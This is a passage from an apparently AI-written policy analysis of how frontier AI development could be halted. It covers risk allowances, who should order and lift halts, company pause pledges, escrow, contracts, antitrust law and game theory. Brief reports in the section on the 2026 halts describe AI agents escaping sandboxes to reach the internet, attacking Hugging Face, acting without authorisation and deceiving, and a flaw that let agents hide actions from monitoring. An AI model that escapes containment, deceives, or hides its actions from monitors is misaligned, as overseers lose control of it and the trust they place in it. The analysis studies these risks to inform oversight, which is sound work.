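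These are good reasons to hire more evaluators, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to the companies, whose experts know more but have a financial interest in continuing. A regulator can notice that a company's safety case omits an obvious danger without repeating the company's research. But a regulator who can't follow the technical argument at all will tend to trust whoever sounds most confident, so an agency should probably have its own technical staff before it gets the power to order a halt.

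Companies have legitimate secrets, and some safety findings would help attackers. These are reasons to withhold information from the public, but not from a halt authority. Evaluators could send their full evidence to the authority in confidence and publish a redacted version. The authority would then hold every frontier developer's secrets in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies, so it might do better to examine the most sensitive records on the companies' premises.

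### Dividing the job

No single body passes all four tests, but several could share the work. Company staff would keep the power to make emergency stops. Evaluators embedded at all the developers would send their findings to a panel of assessors, who would estimate the risk. A regulator would apply the halting rule to the panel's estimates and declare the allowance exhausted. A separate commission would decide when to lift the halt, and elected politicians would set the maximum further risk it could allow.

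Assessors can more easily report what they believe if they are separate from the regulator. If the same people estimated the risk and ordered the halt, they might lower their estimate because they feared the consequences of a halt. A separate commission decides whether to lift a halt because doing so means granting a new allowance, and how much risk the public should accept is not a technical question. Officials who imposed the halt might also be slow to admit that it was no longer necessary.

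The EU already divides some of this work. Its scientific panel can raise an alarm about a model, but only the Commission can order the model's withdrawal. The EU has no separate body to decide when a withdrawn model may return.

Dividing the work between a panel and a regulator delays a halt. Suppose that one agency could estimate the risk and declare a halt in 10 days, while two bodies would need 24 because the regulator has to check the panel's work and hear the companies. The extra 14 days add 0.0047 to the cumulative hazard if the sector's hazard is 1 percent a month. At 3 percent a month they add 0.014, about 13 percent of the allowance of 0.105 used in earlier examples.

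Most of that added risk disappears if an assessor can immediately order a short halt to development while the regulator deliberates. The halt lapses after three weeks unless the regulator confirms it. If the remaining hazard during the halt is 0.2 percent a month, the extra two weeks add only about 0.0009 to the risk.

Letting any one assessor order a halt would cause more false alarms. If each of three assessors has a one in 20 chance of ordering a needless halt in any year, and their errors are independent, needless halts will occur in about one year out of seven. Requiring two signatures would reduce that to less than one year in a hundred, but an assessor who had found a real danger could no longer order a halt alone. Since a needless halt would last only three weeks, one signature seems enough.

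A slow decision to lift the halt harms safety less, because it adds no step hazard. But if the commission takes 60 days, models in use add another 0.004 to the total, and the public waits two months longer for better systems. If only one country halts, those 60 days are also a third of the six months that Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to need to catch up. The commission should therefore have a deadline, but the halt should continue if the commission misses it, because otherwise a company could restart by delaying the review.

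## Promises by one developer to halt alone

Until a government creates a halt authority, a developer can only promise to halt alone when its allowance runs out. It gives up almost nothing by promising this while most of the allowance is left, but keeping the promise may be very expensive.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that the best plan for a government to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government declares that it will never pay for flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from building houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so people who foresee this will build.

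A developer gains from promising to halt as soon as people believe the promise, because it can recruit staff more easily and faces less pressure for strict laws. Suppose these benefits are worth $5 billion, and there is a one in five chance that the allowance will run out. If it did, halting would cost the company $20 billion but spare it risks valued at $4 billion, for a net cost of $16 billion. The expected cost is a fifth of that, or $3.2 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the promise is worth making.

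On the day the allowance runs out, however, the company already has its $5 billion. If breaking the promise would cost it $8 billion in lost trust, it gains by continuing, and it would stop only if that cost were more than $16 billion. People who work this out beforehand won't believe the promise, so the company never gets the $5 billion. An honest developer therefore has a reason to want someone else to be able to enforce its promise.

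### Leading or trailing by a few weeks

How much a halt hurts a developer depends largely on how close its competitors are. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If a developer halts for 26 weeks while its nearest rival continues at the same speed, an eight-week lead becomes an 18-week deficit. A developer that was already eight weeks behind restarts 34 weeks behind and may struggle to catch up.

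The leading developer could pause for up to eight weeks and stay in front, so it loses fairly little from a short halt. But an exhausted allowance does not recover after eight weeks, and granting a new one should depend on safety research that may take many months.

Both companies would also have a respectable excuse for continuing. The leader could argue that stopping would let a less careful company take the lead. The follower could argue that its halt would achieve little because a rival already has a more dangerous model. The follower's excuse is weaker because a second company with a dangerous model raises the chance that one of them loses control.

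### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The main test of a promise to halt alone is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which included a pledge to pause development if the models became too capable for the company to keep them safe. Version 3.0 removed this pledge in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", sets of goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

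Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to *Time* by saying that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others kept developing AI rapidly. He presented the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety.

The earlier example of three developers, each with a hazard of 1 percent a month, can help test Kaplan's argument. If one halts but leaves its existing models in use, its hazard falls to 0.2 percent and the total falls from 3 percent to 2.2 percent. To cancel that gain, the other two developers' hazards would have to rise by 40 percent, perhaps because they hired the halted company's researchers and hurried to win its customers. That seems a large increase for a halt of a few months.

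Kaplan's argument is stronger for a very careful company. If the company's hazard was only 0.4 percent and a halt would cut it to 0.1 percent, a 15 percent rise in the two rivals' hazard would cancel the gain. Anthropic presumably sees itself as such a company. Even so, the argument supports only the conclusion that one company's halt leaves most of the danger in place, not that it makes no difference.

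Amodei says another reason to stay near the front is that other companies copy a leader's safety practices. But he concedes that a company that is not leading can also influence others this way to some extent.

Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic and finds that more worrying than bad faith, because the most safety-focused company in the industry gave up its strongest commitment once it became a disadvantage, without anyone having to lie. The blog notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it removed it, but doesn't claim a causal link. A halt that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would have cost $40 million in 2023 and $3.8 billion in February 2026.

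Anthropic could argue that this was not pure time inconsistency because circumstances had changed. But strong competition was foreseeable, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before Anthropic made the pledge. A developer whose promise to halt assumes that rivals will be far behind, or will halt too, should state that condition from the start.

Anthropic had dropped a commitment from the policy before. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for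 ASL-4. The original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not describe in detail. Anthropic's main list of changes omitted the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page included it.

Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comparing early if-then commitments to a company's first, rough version of a product. He thinks research thorough enough to justify polished rules could easily take decades, so companies should try imperfect ones now and keep improving them. He suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions.

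That is sensible advice for choosing tests and safeguards, which nobody gets right the first time. It suits a promise to halt much less well, because a developer will most want to revise that promise just before it has to stop. The developer could improve its tests whenever it liked but give a year's public notice before weakening its promise to halt. It would then usually have to announce the change before it knew whether it would benefit.

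Anthropic has changed its policy again since February, with an update in August 2026 mentioned in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. Other companies have made similar promises. In December 2025, METR counted eight company policies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's old one, and nine with conditions for halting deployment. Meta, for example, committed in its policy to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. These policies are also voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

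### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

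This clause is more transparent than a firm pledge that the company later deletes, because it states in advance when OpenAI might relax its safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents OpenAI from dropping its safeguards altogether, but it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful serious competitor. If that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with slightly better ones.

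A rival-release clause would be especially harmful under a shared risk allowance. In the example of three developers, a 10 percent allowance lasts 3.5 months. If one developer releases a reckless model and doubles its own hazard, the allowance lasts only 2.6 months. The clause would then let the other two take more risk just when all three need to halt sooner.

OpenAI could reply that strict safeguards on its own model achieve little if criminals can use the rival's model instead. As with withdrawals, this is a fair point about misuse but not about loss of control.

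### The halts of 2026

Both companies halted some of their work in 2026. The table lists the main cases, drawn mostly from reports by Help Net Security, The Tribune and Daily Sabah.

| What the company halted | Length | Reason it gave | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, August | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Smaller training runs and tests |
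| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests, August | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | An agent reached the internet through a configuration error | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Permanent for that version | More deception, and acting without permission | Further training from the same base model |
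| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | Time to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment | Small-scale research, and use of existing models |

OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher safety standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Help Net Security reports that the new requirements took a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

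The Tribune reports that before OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, its break-out tests found previously unknown software flaws that let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Even a short halt can therefore be useful when a company uses it to look for a specific weakness.

But OpenAI decided by itself that the repairs were good enough. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*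 (2026).

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users, thezvi reports. A company has reason to withhold a product its customers would dislike even if it has made no promise to halt. OpenAI also hopes to use the same base model for later versions, so it may have lost only the work from the final stages.

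Anthropic says that no incident prompted its six-week delay of pretraining. Daily Sabah quotes Amodei calling the extra time "very substantial in a race". If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But Amodei acknowledges that ongoing smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

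Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote that the setbacks had led to "costly delays". In October, Amodei described an earlier, longer delay in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

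That quotation appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which otherwise harshly criticizes the November announcement. The blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the products that bring in money arrived on schedule.

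The objection about verification is strong, but the problem can be fixed. METR already has a team inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and that team could presumably confirm whether a large pretraining run had started. Anthropic would only have to let METR publish the run's start date.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, so investors did not seem to mind the delay. The rise doesn't prove that they welcomed it, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors might also react very differently to a halt with no end date.

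These cases are evidence that one company can halt alone despite competition. Anthropic even did more than it promised when it delayed its next model nine months after deleting its pledge to pause. Yet in its filing for a stock market listing, as thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company treats most measures to slow the frontier as useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

The halts are much weaker evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to stop when its risk allowance runs out. None began because a cumulative total had reached a limit. The companies chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to resume, so they could limit their losses to what they were willing to accept. If a month of safety research lowers later hazard by 8.3 percent, as Gan assumes, Anthropic's six weeks would lower it by about 11 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but a sector that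 has used up its allowance would need a much larger one.

### Automatic triggers

Several mechanisms could discourage a company from breaking its promise, or take the decision away from the people tempted to break it. The most direct is an automatic trigger. A company could program its computing clusters to block large training jobs once the recorded hazard reached the allowance. The automatic pause in OpenAI's training guidelines is similar, but it responds to unanswered alerts.

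A developer can lift a halt it has imposed on itself, so someone else would need to control the halt. The cloud company that rents out the chips has the technical means to do this. But Google and Amazon, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose from a halt both as suppliers and as shareholders. An independent trustee would be better placed to give the order, and the cloud company would be obliged by contract to carry it out.

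A trigger must also depend on a number that the developer can't easily adjust. If the company's own staff estimate the hazard, they can delay the halt by lowering their estimate, without tampering with the mechanism that enforces it.

### Money in escrow

A developer could deposit money with a trustee and lose it if it failed to halt. In the example at the start of this section, breaking the promise cost the developer $8 billion in lost trust, but it had to cost more than $16 billion to deter the developer. A deposit of just over $8 billion would make up the difference if the trustee were certain to detect and prove a breach. If the trustee had only a one-in-two chance of doing so, the deposit would have to exceed $16 billion.

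The largest developers could afford such a deposit. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. A $16 billion deposit would be about an eighth of that. A start-up could not afford as much, though it would usually have less to gain from breaking its promise. No frontier developer appears to have made a deposit of this kind.

The size of the escrow deposit is hard to set in advance because the more a developer stands to gain by breaking its promise, the larger the deposit needed to deter it. A company that believed it was weeks away from dominating the world economy would give up $16 billion without much hesitation. Escrow therefore works best for halts that begin early, before a lead is worth far more than the deposit. A safety research fund would be a better recipient of forfeited money than a rival, which would have a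 reason to claim a breach.

### Contracts

Outsiders can do little to enforce a promise in a company policy, but if the promise is in a contract, the other party can sue. A developer could promise its investors or large customers that it would halt, and agree that a court could order it to do so. Investors might be reluctant to enforce a clause that lowered the value of their shares. Hospitals or insurers with no stake in the company would be more reliable enforcers.

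Anthropic's largest known contracts give it a financial reason not to halt. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, it owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. The agreements commit it to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, the $450 billion is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks.

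A developer that halted could still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. But if it also withdrew its models, it would be paying for machines it could barely use. A developer that wanted to keep its promise could negotiate a right to suspend payments or resell the capacity during a safety halt. The cloud companies would charge for this right, and their price would roughly indicate how likely they thought a halt was.

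### Disclosure to shareholders

Listed companies also have legal duties to investors. On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, apparently the pause Amodei announced in November. Anthropic also warned in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

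The State of AI, a little-known site, argues that these warnings mean more than a chief executive's essays because the company is legally liable for them. Tech Trenches agrees insofar as it believes Anthropic really did move its training date. The warnings also make halting easier, since shareholders who bought after reading them would struggle to claim that a pause surprised them.

Anthropic can truthfully warn investors that it may halt without being obliged to do so. Its IPO filing describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also acknowledges that new models could develop too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them and put safeguards in place, but it contains no known promise to stop at a stated level of risk. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic even tells investors that its core plan is to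 have AI improve itself and that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, a long halt would block the plan that investors have been told the company needs.

The founders could resist shareholders who objected to a halt because they hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body. This structure would not stop the founders from breaking a promise to halt.

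### Liability

If courts make a company pay for the harm its models cause, breaking a promise to halt becomes more expensive. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. thezvi strongly agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

Liability is weakest against the worst outcomes. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. If the chance of that damage is 1 percent, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion. After an irreversible AI takeover, there might be no court to award damages. Liability is more useful against smaller incidents that give warning of larger ones. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to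 The Tribune, and claims from even a few of them could make careless training runs less attractive.

In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. In his motion, he argues that AI companies say they can't stop unless governments force them to, and that they have asked the government "to tie them to the mast". (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.) thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit, and some commentators expect it to fail on free speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

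### Rights for staff to refuse

A frontier company can't train a model if enough of its researchers decline to help. It could therefore give staff a contractual right to refuse work on new models once the allowance runs out, without losing their jobs or shares. thezvi would like the people who can veto a training run to include technical staff, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management.

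Reputation already gives employees some influence. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. If Anthropic broke an important promise, those recruits could leave for the same reason. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A single resignation doesn't stop a training run and removes a critic from the company, whereas a right to refuse would let such people object and stay.

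Employees would find the right hardest to use when it mattered most. OpenAI's staff had the power to overturn a board decision in 2023, but they used it to bring back a chief executive who wanted to move quickly. Employees who own shares lose money in a halt, as founders do, and if one employee refuses to do the work, a manager can give it to someone more willing.

Anthropic has an unusual class of employee shares that could reduce this problem. thezvi describes them as carrying votes on special matters but no claim on profits, and as allocated almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity. Because of those pledges, the holders have less of their own money at stake. A company with such shares could require the holders' consent before it weakened a promise to halt, although the holders might still oppose a halt that reduced the value of their donations.

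## Promises to halt only if others do

A developer that would lose too much by halting alone can instead make a conditional commitment, a promise to halt only if named others do too. Anthropic came close to making one in June 2026, four months after it deleted its pledge to pause. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it would expect to slow or pause its own work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise because it states only what the company expects to do. Anthropic also recognised that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes, but its statement about rivals includes none of these.

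### A game with two developers

Suppose a shared allowance has run out and two developers must each decide whether to halt or keep racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to the AI race.

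If the payoff from racing alone is only 2, each developer does best by doing what its rival does. A developer that believes its rival will halt with probability p expects 3p from halting and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should halt if p is above one half.

Which game the developers are in depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose halting together is worth 3 to each developer, while racing alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong and 0 after a catastrophe. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, racing alone has an expected payoff of 3.8, which is still better than halting together. At 25 percent the two payoffs are equal, and at 50 percent racing alone is worth only 2. Two developers with the same commercial interests may therefore disagree about halting because they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently.

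A conditional commitment helps in both games. Once one developer has credibly promised to halt if the second does, the second gets 3 by halting and 1 by racing. It can no longer get 4 or 2 by racing while the first halts, because the first won't halt alone.

If racing alone is worth 2, neither developer wants to break a mutual halt, and the promise only has to reassure them. If it is worth 4, the developer that made the promise gains by breaking it as soon as its rival stops, so something has to bind both at once, such as a law, a contract or equipment that neither controls.

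Neither promise works unless each side can see what the other is doing. Let c be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat immediately, after which both sides race. With the higher temptation, cheating has an average payoff of 4 − 3c, which is less than the 3 from halting together only if c is above one third. With the lower temptation, the average is 2 − c, which is always less than 3, but a developer still can't be sure that its rival sees the payoffs that way.

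How quickly inspectors detect cheating also matters. If the payoffs build up evenly over a 12-month halt, a party that cheats must stay undetected for more than eight months to benefit. In reality, a few months of secret training might produce a model that decides the race, so inspectors would have much less time.

### Choosing the condition

With more than two developers, a commitment has to specify how many must join before it takes effect. In the earlier example, three developers each have a hazard of 1 percent a month, and a halt cuts a developer's hazard to 0.2 percent. The sector's hazard falls from 3 percent to 0.6 percent if all three halt, but to 1.4 percent if only two do, and the third may win their customers.

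Requiring all three gives the best result but lets any one of them prevent the halt. A lower minimum removes that veto but rewards whoever stays out. The Paris climate agreement took effect only once at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. An AI agreement could similarly require a certain share of frontier computing power, so that several small companies couldn't trigger it while the leader continued development.

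Developers could also halt in matching steps. For example, one developer could stop for two weeks and extend the halt only if the others also stop for two weeks. No developer would then risk more than two weeks at a time. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments trusted by all parties could make this kind of gradual de-escalation possible, though any frontier company could end it by defecting.

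The steps have to be defined precisely. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but OpenAI later granted much narrower access. A two-week halt could have the same problem if one company stopped all reinforcement learning and another stopped only its largest run.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), describes the most developed scheme for companies. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. Researchers then investigate the capability and find ways to reduce the danger. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

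If developers promise to halt only if others do, one that finds something alarming can report it without falling behind. But a company far behind the leader might then be tempted to fail a test if the failure would stop everyone, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor run the tests.

A capability triggers the scheme, so the scheme would need to change to enforce an allowance. The auditor would announce when the shared total had run out, and every developer would then halt, including those whose own models had passed.

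### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to stop developing products may be illegal in the United States, even if its purpose is safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output. The table summarises his view of Alaga and Schuett's versions of a coordinated pause, with a legal mandate added.

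| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | More defensible, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| They sign a formal agreement with each other | High, with a risk of automatic condemnation |
| A law requires them to stop | Mostly disappears |

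Antitrust law discourages companies from making a conditional commitment credible, because notifying rivals, verifying their halt and punishing defection all help to prove an illegal agreement. A voluntary halt without such an agreement is legally safe but doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

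A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue whatever federal officials had decided.

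Lawyers and companies have since looked for ways around the problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety work. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

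In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing law offers only partial protection from antitrust risk. Its main example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces that risk for some joint research ventures. The firm also warns of risks outside antitrust, including directors' duties to shareholders, trade secrets and export controls.

The White House Accord probably doesn't help much. Mint reports that Altman thinks discussing shared capability measures could further the accord's goals. But the accord is voluntary. Felstead argues that a legal mandate is safe because a company obeying a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors, and a company following a voluntary accord can't make that argument as easily.

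The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that rules to pace AI would benefit incumbents, since only rich, established companies could meet them. The objection has some merit. Companies that halted together would save the cost of developing their next models while still selling their current ones, and they would no longer fear that a rival might produce something better. An antitrust exemption should therefore cover only the halt. It should forbid any discussion of prices or customers, let an outsider decide when the halt is triggered, and expire unless the government renews it. Even then, a joint halt would protect the leading companies' position while it lasted, as would any halt that bound newcomers.

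### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even with legal permission, developers would have to agree on when the condition had been met. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

Students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The players could first propose a target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

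When the players knew the threshold, they almost always avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Players still supported ambitious targets, then gave far too little to meet them.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns a game in which players want to match each other into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is exactly there, a player who keeps back a one-euro chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. Adding the 5-cent return, the player gets back only 20 cents for a euro. The whole group gains €2, so each player wants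 the others to contribute.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg kept the middle of the range of possible tipping points at 150 chips and varied its width. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. In the 2012 game, the change should come at a width of about 16 chips, because in a narrower range a one-euro chip repays the player who gives it.

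Real developers are fewer than the students with poker chips, can watch each other for months, and have far more at stake. But the result is still discouraging if people disagree about when the allowance runs out. The three assessors in the earlier example thought it would last one month, 10.5 months and 105 months. A developer that had promised to halt when the allowance ran out could honestly believe that date was years away, and its rivals couldn't tell whether it believed this or was making an excuse.

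An allowance poses a further difficulty, absent from the experiments, because nothing physical happens when the total reaches 0.105. The next month adds about as much danger as the last, so even a developer who knew the count perfectly wouldn't have the selfish reason to stop that the students had when they knew the threshold.

The conditional commitment has to give developers a reason not to cross the limit. They could agree on a published limit and an assessor whose count they all accept, and if anyone developed past the limit, the others would be released from their promise to halt. Crossing it would then reduce a developer's payoff from 3 to 1, whatever the true hazard is. The fixed charges for each capability level described earlier would suit this, because the parties could work out in advance when the count would reach the limit. Even if the agreed limit were somewhat inaccurate, it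 would probably produce more cooperation than a better estimate that developers dispute.

### What the current proposals would bind

The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent ceiling limits each month's risk but not the total. The four initiatives below give no number for risk, and they differ greatly in how binding they would be.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from the leading companies, and the letter's own site, Pacing the Frontier (2026), later listed 1,171. The signatories, who include Amodei and Pachocki, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not bind anyone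 to slow down, and it includes no method of checking. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, as companies, to the tech employees' call. But OpenAI wrote only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the call and said he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

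Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes the rising capability limits described earlier, with perplexity as part of the shared measure. The limits would bind every frontier developer that accepted them, but the proposal gives no figure for them and doesn't say who would enforce them or how compliance would be checked. According to NDTV Profit, Altman called it "a high-level idea".

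The two men also describe the problem that a conditional commitment is meant to solve. They write that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has taken one step alone by publishing its perplexity scores, although they are commercially sensitive. Rivals could do the same immediately, and because each company would decide for itself, this should carry less antitrust risk than a joint limit.

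Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a far more specific international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors it |
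| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues cite figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computation.

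To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would also use their intelligence agencies, records of power consumption, inspections on demand and whistleblowers.

No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one, so small violations would be hard to catch. A hidden frontier-scale run would need many more chips and much more power, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it.

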